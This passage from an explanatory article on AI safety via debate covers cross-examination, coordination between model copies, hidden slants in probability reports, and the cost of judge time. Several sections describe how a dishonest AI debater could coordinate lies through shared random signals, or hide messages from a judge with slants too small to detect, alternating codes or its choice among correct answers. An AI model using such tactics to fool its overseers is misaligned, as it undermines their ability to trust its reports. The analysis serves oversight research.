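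Brown-Cohen and colleagues later stopped assuming that the honest debater has unlimited computing power, which meant giving up exponentially long proofs. In their simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation with *T* steps, the honest debater needs time roughly proportional to *T* log *T*, even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. Cross-examination allows the judge to skip the rest of the transcript. Without it, their protocol requires her to read whole intermediate states, which may be very long.

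The protocol covers only reasoning that people could check in full if they had enough time. The debaters must also be able to predict accurately what a person would say at each step. Bob can then find the wrong step in any flawed argument by carrying out the computation himself.

### Limits of isolation

#### Agreeing without talking

Alice's copies can tell the same lie without communicating, because they are copies of the same model and may have settled on the lie before Bob asks anything. This helps Bob somewhat, since the lie won't change in response to his questions. But if Alice adds 62,500 to every cell of the town's accounts, her copies will repeat the inflated figures, and Bob gains nothing unless he can disprove one of those figures.

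Copies can coordinate on a randomly chosen story. *15-888 Computational Game Solving* (2021), a set of lecture notes, describes how teammates who can't talk to each other can use a common clock to generate the same random number and choose a plan with it. If Alice's copies can see a signal that Bob can't, they could pick one of a thousand false accounts and all defend it. Bob could learn individual answers by asking, but he could no longer predict the rest of the record as the NEXP proof requires. So the copies should not share timestamps or random seeds either. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* raises a related concern that separate runs of a deployed AI system might coordinate without contact because the same underlying system produces them.

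A saved copy can't see which subclaim Bob has challenged, but it may predict the challenge correctly and give the answer that suits Alice. One commenter therefore preferred that Bob question Alice directly as soon as he suspects an ambiguity, even if he then has to abandon one line of attack and start another.

#### A game without a stable outcome

Cross-examination rewards Alice for being predictable to her own copies and unpredictable to Bob, who is another copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues suspected that such a game has no *equilibrium*, meaning that whatever strategies the two sides use, at least one side would gain by switching.

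They compared it to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two. All four players are copies of each other, teammates lose if they choose different moves, and neither team can coordinate in secret. A team that always plays rock loses to a team that always plays paper. If teammates choose at random, they match only a third of the time, so a team that sticks to one move usually beats them. Whatever strategies the teams use, at least one team would do better by switching to another.

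If teammates shared a secret signal, they could use it to pick the same random move, and the game would have an equilibrium. In a debate, though, such a signal would help Alice's copies coordinate their lies. Without one, the debaters might never stop switching between ways of lying or questioning during training. Barnes and colleagues expected that this could produce strange or unstable behaviour.

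#### Honest inconsistency

Honest copies can contradict each other too. A commenter worried that Bob could ask a question so obscure and irrelevant that two honest copies would answer it differently, such as whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it.

The rule that lets Bob pick one answer out of ten makes this worse. Suppose an honest Alice would say "yes" to such a question 90% of the time. Ten copies then give at least one "yes" and one "no" in 65% of cases, and Bob can quote whichever contradicts her. Even at 99%, he gets a contradiction nearly 10% of the time. Showing the judge all ten answers would reveal that most agree, but would give the judge more to read. The judge also has to decide whether a difference matters. "Dog" and "canine" mean the same thing, and even a real difference in meaning may not affect the argument.

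The judge also can't tell from a contradiction between copies whether Alice meant to deceive. An honest debater may not have noticed that a word has two meanings. Under the 2019 rules, a debater loses if there is compelling evidence that they misled the judge, so an honest Alice could lose over an accidental ambiguity that one clarification would have fixed.

#### Flaws that neither side knows

Copies can't reveal a flaw that Alice doesn't know about. In the debate about water squirting from two pipes, for example, neither side could say which step was wrong, so copies of Alice would all explain each step the same way.

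Bob could also ask a copy of Alice whether a perpetual-motion machine is possible, without mentioning the pipes, and quote its "no". This would show the judge that Alice accepts a principle that her conclusion violates. But the contradiction doesn't show which step is faulty, so the judge would still have to weigh one large argument against another, which the recursive format was meant to avoid.

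Prover-estimator debate was designed to address such flaws, but unlike cross-examination, it doesn't penalise Alice for contradictions between subclaims at the same level. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists combining the two as an open problem.

### Slants too small for a single check

A debater can also pass every individual check while slanting all her answers slightly in one direction. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses this in a protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed for judgments on which people disagree. For example, raters reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn may disagree about which studies have a clear flaw.

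1. Alice states the probability that a rater would say "yes", for instance 75%.
2. Alice asks an isolated copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks an isolated copy of Alice for another. They add the two and drop any whole number, so 0.62 and 0.71 give 0.33. If the result is at most 0.75, the debate continues as if the answer were "yes".
3. Bob can stop the debate at any round and dispute Alice's probability. The judge then collects a large sample of human answers. Alice loses if her figure is too far from the sample's, and otherwise wins.
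4. If Bob never objects, the answer at the end of the process stands.

Here, isolation instead prevents either side from steering the draw, because neither copy knows the other number. The result is random as long as one of the numbers is random.

The judge tolerates errors smaller than 1/(4*d*), where *d* is about 150 times *K*, a limit on how strongly the final result reacts to small errors. If every probability along the way shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of a final "yes" shifts by less than *K* points. For *K* = 1, *d* is about 150 and the tolerance is about 0.17 percentage points.

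#### What a slant can carry

Suppose Alice adds the same small amount to every probability when a hidden fact is true and subtracts it when the fact is false. Holland and colleagues prove that if this amount is below 1/(16*d*), or about 0.04 points for *K* = 1, an honest Bob will almost never have reason to object. Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 points of the probability that the process would have produced a "yes" on its own.

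So the slant hardly affects the verdict. The danger is that Alice uses the debate to tell the judge something else. In one of their examples, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, and Alice also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. She can prove the bridge is unsafe using evidence that also points to neglect.

The leaked information grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds times the square of the slant, until little uncertainty about the hidden fact remains. If Alice halves the slant, she needs about four times as many rounds to convey the same amount. The proof assumes that the hidden fact is initially uncertain and that each probability is between 1% and 99%.

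#### Checking a window of rounds

Holland and colleagues let Bob make a second kind of objection, that Alice's last *W* reports have drifted in one direction. The judge then samples human answers for all *W* rounds and averages their signed differences from Alice's figures. Random sampling errors partly cancel, so their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√*W*, but a constant slant doesn't cancel.

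With this check, Alice wins at most 1 time in 150 if her slant is at least 1/(*d*√*W*). If she doesn't slant her reports and her claim is true, she wins at least 60% of the time. The table shows the effect of a longer window for *K* = 1. The last column is derived from the number of samples the protocol requires for each round.

| Rounds in the window | Smallest slant covered (percentage points) | Judge's samples, compared with a one-round check |
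|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 1 × |
| 16 | 0.17 | 26 × |
| 256 | 0.042 | 560 × |
| 1,024 | 0.021 | 2,600 × |
| 10,000 | 0.0067 | 30,000 × |

A window of 256 rounds is just long enough to cover a slant of 1/(16*d*), the size below which one-round checks fail to catch Alice. Covering a slant half that size takes four times as many rounds and more than four times as many samples, though the debaters do the same amount of sampling in each round. The one-round check already needs about 20 million human answers at the constants used in the proof, so the table shows how the requirements grow but doesn't describe checks anyone could run.

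The theorem covers one strategy, in which Alice slants every report by the same amount in the same direction. She could instead raise her figures in odd rounds and lower them in even rounds if the hidden fact is true, and do the reverse if it is false. The slants would cancel over any even number of consecutive rounds, so the average would not reveal the fact, but an observer who knew the code could still read the message. Holland and colleagues therefore say that their result limits the strategy they studied but doesn't make transcripts confidential.

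Alice can also send a message without slanting any probability, by choosing among correct answers. In another of their examples, she has to find one marked entry in a long list. Three quarters of the marked entries are in the second half if the hidden fact is true, and in the first half if it is false. An observer who started with even odds can therefore guess the fact correctly 75% of the time, even from a marked entry chosen at random. If Alice knows the fact, she can strengthen the hint by searching the corresponding half more often, and every entry she names will still be correct.

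## What does the extra checking cost in judge time and debate length?

Extra checking can require a human to decide more questions or read more text before deciding them, or it can require the debaters to do more computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues separate these three demands in their definition of doubly-efficient debate, which rates a protocol by the debaters' running time, the judge's running time and the number of times the judge consults human judgment.

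Only the last of these uses up human judgments. A debater predicts from its training what a person would say, but the judge's questions have to be answered by a real person. In their scheme, people answer these questions only during training. After that, people trust Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw.

The table places the main methods on the three budgets, for a tree with three subclaims per claim and five levels.

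| Method | Leaf judgments by people | What a person reads besides the leaves | Work for the debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One single-path debate | 1 | 5 decompositions | 5 decompositions and the challenges to them |
| Whole tree | 243 | 121 decompositions | 121 decompositions |
| Whole tree, each leaf judged five times | 1,215 | 121 decompositions | 121 decompositions |
| Three decompositions at every node | 59,049 | 22,143 decompositions | 22,143 decompositions |
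| Cross-examination, added to any of these | none extra | one quoted exchange | about ten answers per question |
| Consistency checks, added to any of these | only where answers clash | the clashing answers | answers to overlapping questions |

At one minute per leaf, judging every leaf in the tree takes about four hours. With three decompositions at every node, it takes 984 hours, or nearly six months of full-time work, not counting the time to read the decompositions.

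A model trained to imitate human judges could judge the leaves in their place. Barnes and Christiano suggest this for arguments small enough to check in full, with both debaters writing out everything and the model checking it for flaws. This replaces human judge time with computation, but if the model misjudges a leaf, running it again is unlikely to correct the error.

### What the judge has to read

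Under the 2019 rules of Barnes and colleagues, the judge has little to read. In each round, each of the two debaters gets 250 characters for an argument and another 250 for objections, so five rounds come to at most 5,000 characters, or about 800 words. The judge concentrates on the last round and looks at earlier ones only to understand what the claims mean.

Cross-examination adds little to this, because Bob quotes only one exchange, which has at most 400 characters and replaces an argument of up to 250 characters.

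Extra decompositions are harder to keep away from the judge. Under a majority rule, Bob has to break two of a claim's three decompositions to refute it, and to break each one he has to refute a subclaim that has three decompositions of its own. Even if he knows where every lie is, a full refutation over five levels takes 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 leaf judgments instead of one. Under "any one suffices", he has to break all three each time, which takes 3<sup>5</sup> = 243. Only "all must hold" keeps the refutation to a single leaf, but that rule rejects the most true claims.

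If the judge followed just one of these branches, as in an ordinary single-path debate, she would see only one decomposition fail at each level and would have to take the others on trust.

### Asking again or decomposing again

If people only make occasional slips, asking the same leaf question again can correct them with much less work than redundant decompositions. The calculated figures below assume that each answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong and that every decomposition is valid.

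| Method | Judgments | Chance that at least one leaf verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Each leaf judged once | 243 | 91% |
| Majority of three answers per leaf | 729 | 7% |
| Majority of five answers per leaf | 1,215 | 0.24% |

The judge can save more by stopping early. If the first two answers agree, a third can't change the majority, so a majority of three needs about 490 judgments on average. A majority of five needs about 740, because the judge can stop after three matching answers.

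Using three decompositions at every node would also reduce the error, to less than one in ten million according to the recursion used for node voting. But this would take 59,049 judgments, enough to ask each of the original 243 questions 243 times. Redundant decompositions are therefore a wasteful way to guard against independent errors at the leaves.

Redundant decompositions are worth the extra judging when the errors are in the decompositions themselves. Suppose all leaf verdicts are right, but each decomposition has a 1% chance of being faulty, for example because its subclaims don't add up to the claim. The tree contains 121 decompositions, so at least one is faulty 70% of the time. Asking the leaf questions again can't fix this, since the answers were already right. Using three independent decompositions at every node would cut the rate of wrong verdicts on true claims to 0.04%.

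Before adding redundancy, it would help to know which kind of error is more common. A small trial could measure this by having experts check every leaf in a sample of failed arguments and counting how many failed even though all the leaves were right. Repetition also doesn't correct a bias that all the judges share.

### Repeating a single-path debate

A single-path debate requires only one leaf judgment but may miss a planted error. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, a dishonest Alice loses with probability at least 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*</sup>, where *ρ* is the sensitivity and *d* is the number of levels. With a *ρ* of 4 and five levels, this minimum is 1 in 1,024.

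The number of repetitions also depends on how sure the judge wants to be. For a 95% chance of catching Alice, the judge needs about 3,070 debates (3 × 1,024). Li and colleagues let the required certainty rise with the length *n* of the question, which makes the number of debates proportional to *ρ*<sup>*d*</sup> log *n*. If *n* is a million and the chance of missing a lie has to be below one in a million, the judge needs about 14,000 debates.

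If each claim rests on 99 papers, five levels give 9.5 billion leaves, so 3,070 judgments are very few compared with judging every leaf. Alice has to state a verdict on 495 subclaims in each debate, or about 1.5 million altogether, and Bob has to work out which subclaims to favour. This takes a lot of computation, but still far less than a full search.

In the tree with three subclaims per claim, *ρ* can't be 4, because it never exceeds the number of subclaims. If the argument is conjunctive, *ρ* is 3, and a 95% chance of catching a lie takes about 730 debates. A judge who reads the whole tree makes 243 judgments and is certain to find the lie if none of them are mistaken. At five levels, random repetition beats a full search only if *ρ* is below about four fifths of the number of subclaims.

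If the judge is wrong about 1% of leaves, an honest Alice loses about 31 of the 3,070 debates by accident, while a dishonest Alice may lose only three because of her lies. Asking every leaf question five times would separate the two, but it would take some 12,000 extra judgments. If the judge instead asks again only when Alice loses, four more answers for each of the 31 accidental defeats add about 120 judgments, and an honest Alice has only about a 2% chance that any of those defeats stands.

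### Buying fewer judgments with longer debates

Some theorems give far smaller numbers. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to always reach the right verdict, counting bits from both the original input and everything the debaters write.

Their main method reuses the idea behind doubly-efficient debate, where Alice writes out every step and Bob points to a wrong one. Here the steps are *gates*, each combining two bits into one. The judge reads which gate Bob picked, then that gate's result and two inputs.

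Identifying one of *s* gates takes log<sub>2</sub> *s* bits, so the judge reads log<sub>2</sub> *s* + 3 bits in total. For a million gates, that is 23 bits, 20 of which only identify the gate.

The same method can check the work of a judge. If an ordinary debate needs a long calculation to decide who won, Alice writes out that calculation too, and Bob points to a wrong step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that, for every question that debate can decide efficiently, the judge needs only a number of queries proportional to log *n*, for an input of *n* bits. They also prove that she needs at least log<sub>2</sub> *n* queries if the answer depends on every bit, which is 20 for a million bits. Letting her pick queries at random reduces that minimum by at most about three.

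The paper concludes that a million-bit input needs around 20 queries however complex the problem is. That seems too optimistic, because the upper bound grows with the size of the computation. For a trillion gates, the method takes 43 bits rather than 23, which is still a small number.

The newer method reduces the judge's reading but makes the debate longer. In an earlier method from the same paper, the debaters take turns tracing the computation back from the final result to a single input, and the judge reads every turn. For a computation with a million gates and a depth of 1,000, this takes about 1,000 short turns, and the judge reads about 1,000 bits. With the newer method she reads 23 bits, but Alice has to write a million entries. The definition puts no limit on the length of the debate.

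These figures seem to contradict the lower bound of Li and colleagues, under which a judge with a *ρ* of 4 and five levels needs at least about 900 judgments. The results differ because Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which gate is wrong, while Li and colleagues count each time Bob consults human judgment to find out. The logarithmic bound doesn't apply to an obfuscated argument, because Bob can't point to the wrong step.

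The theorem also assumes a judge who never misreads a bit, and it measures the judge's work in bits rather than time. A judge can read one digit of Bob's pointer without thought, but could need an afternoon to decide a single bit that records whether a contract clause is fair. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power, questions about human values and tests with real language models as open problems.

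The spot checks of Chen and colleagues also save human judgments, but without cryptography, the checker's own computing time grows with the size of the computation. A program can do that part, so it needn't take up human time.

### How good are real judges?

The calculations so far assume people who are right 99% of the time. The OpenAI team's target for whole debates was lower, at over 90% accuracy within ten minutes. That is still a high threshold, and Barnes and colleagues chose it partly because it is quick to test. An earlier plan was to collect many verdicts from online workers and check whether debate gave a statistical improvement over no debate, but those workers tended to rush.

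Better judges take more effort to find. Barnes and Christiano later accepted only people who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they were careful but not experts. Even then, some leaves would have required a judge to be at least 99% confident. More votes don't help much, because if ten careful people each think a claim is 97% likely, their shared view is still 97%.

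The most recent measurement with human judges falls well short of these targets. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), 92 people each read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on an unfamiliar topic in science or technology, such as 1970s American policy on supersonic passenger flights. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading.

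After the debates, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028), which is only slightly better than chance. It started below 50% because many judges found the false statements plausible. When a single AI adviser argued for one side instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although the judges became more confident.

#### Why 115 judges may not be enough

A majority vote could in principle make up for weak judges. If each of *n* independent votes is right with probability *p*, the majority is right about 95% of the time when

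*n* ≈ 1.645<sup>2</sup> × *p*(1 − *p*) / (*p* − 0.5)<sup>2</sup>.

With *p* = 0.576, *n* is roughly 115. To reach the 99% assumed above for the leaves, the judge would need about 230 votes per question, or 56,000 for all 243 leaves. Leaf questions ought to be easier than whole debates, so these figures illustrate the risk of using a weak judge and are not an estimate for a real tree.

The formula also requires that each vote be right 57.6% of the time *on the question at hand*, but the experiment measured an average over many questions, which could include the same mix of easier and harder ones as Liu's example. If judges are right 70% of the time on half of the questions and 45% on the other half, a majority vote of 115 judges is almost always right on the first half but right only about 14% of the time on the second, so overall it is right 57% of the time, no better than one judge.

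The experiment found a split of about this size between judges. Those who began with a correct belief about the general topic ended at 70.2%, and those who began with a false one ended at 44.4%. If most people share the false belief, a larger panel would mostly confirm it. The researchers sorted the human judges into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and the majority vote was right in 62.5% of the groups. It was right in 83.3% of the groups where most members had started with the correct general belief, and in 41.7% of the others.

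In a separate condition, small groups talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate, but this didn't improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Expanding panels of AI judges from three members to seven didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

The judges' confidence was more useful. Of the human judges who read a debate on the question they had to answer, 61.3% were right, compared with 75.0% of those who were at least 85% confident afterwards. Only 27.6% of verdicts were that confident, so getting one takes about 3.6 verdicts on average. A majority vote of three independent judges, each with a 61.3% chance of being right, would be right only 67% of the time. But confident verdicts may come mostly from easier questions, in which case the method would leave the hard ones without an answer.

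### Paying to go deeper

Judge time also depends on the length of the debate. The 2019 rules limited the number of rounds in advance. Barnes and Christiano later replaced this limit with *recursion payments*. They worried that a dishonest debater could keep asking the same question whenever it was her turn to choose a branch, so that the debate would never reach anything the judge could decide.

After each round, both debaters say whether they would give up a small part of their score to continue:

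- If neither would, the debate ends and the judge decides.
- If one would, that debater pays and chooses the next branch.
- If both would, a random draw decides which of them does.

Suppose a debate is worth 100 points and a debater loses 2 points for each round they add. If Bob knows of a false subclaim and expects to gain 30 points by exposing it two levels down, he continues, giving up 4 points. If Alice stalls for fifty rounds, she loses all the points she could have won. The debate therefore goes deep only where a debater expects the next level to change the verdict, and the judge doesn't spend time on branches that both debaters consider settled.

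The point deductions don't help with obfuscated arguments, and may make things worse. If one of 1,024 leaves is false and Bob has to guess his way down ten levels, he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning 100 points. His expected gain is about a tenth of a point, and he could lose up to 20 points getting there. He does better to stop pursuing his objection, but then the judge can't tell whether he has no case or can't find the flaw. Smaller deductions would keep Bob searching longer, but would also let Alice stall for longer.

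### Where a fixed budget is best spent

Redundant decompositions don't have to be used at every level. Each level that has them triples the number of leaves, wherever it is in the tree, but the benefit depends heavily on the level. The table gives calculated results for a true claim and a majority of three, again assuming that all leaf verdicts are right and that each decomposition independently has a 1% chance of being faulty.

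| Where claims have three decompositions | Leaf judgments | Wrong verdict at the top |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 243 | 70% |
| Only at the top claim | 729 | 79% |
| Only one level above the leaves | 729 | 35% |
| Only two levels above the leaves | 729 | 22% |
| Two and three levels above the leaves | 2,187 | 5.3% |
| Everywhere except one level above the leaves | 19,683 | 0.04% |
| Everywhere | 59,049 | 0.04% |

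Voting only at the top is again worse than not voting at all. Voting only at the lowest level is too early, because it leaves 40 decompositions above it unprotected. If the judge has time for only one redundant level, it should be just high enough for a few errors to have accumulated below it. The lowest redundant level triples the total from 19,683 to 59,049 but barely helps.

The table applies only to accidental errors. Against a planted error, extra decompositions make Bob's random search longer, so the judge should spend her time on repeated debates instead. Even then, improving the argument helps more than adding debates. If Alice can find a decomposition with a *ρ* of 3 instead of 4, the judge needs about 730 debates rather than 3,070 for a 95% chance of catching a lie over five levels. Searching for such a decomposition uses the debaters' computation, which usually costs less than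 a person's time.
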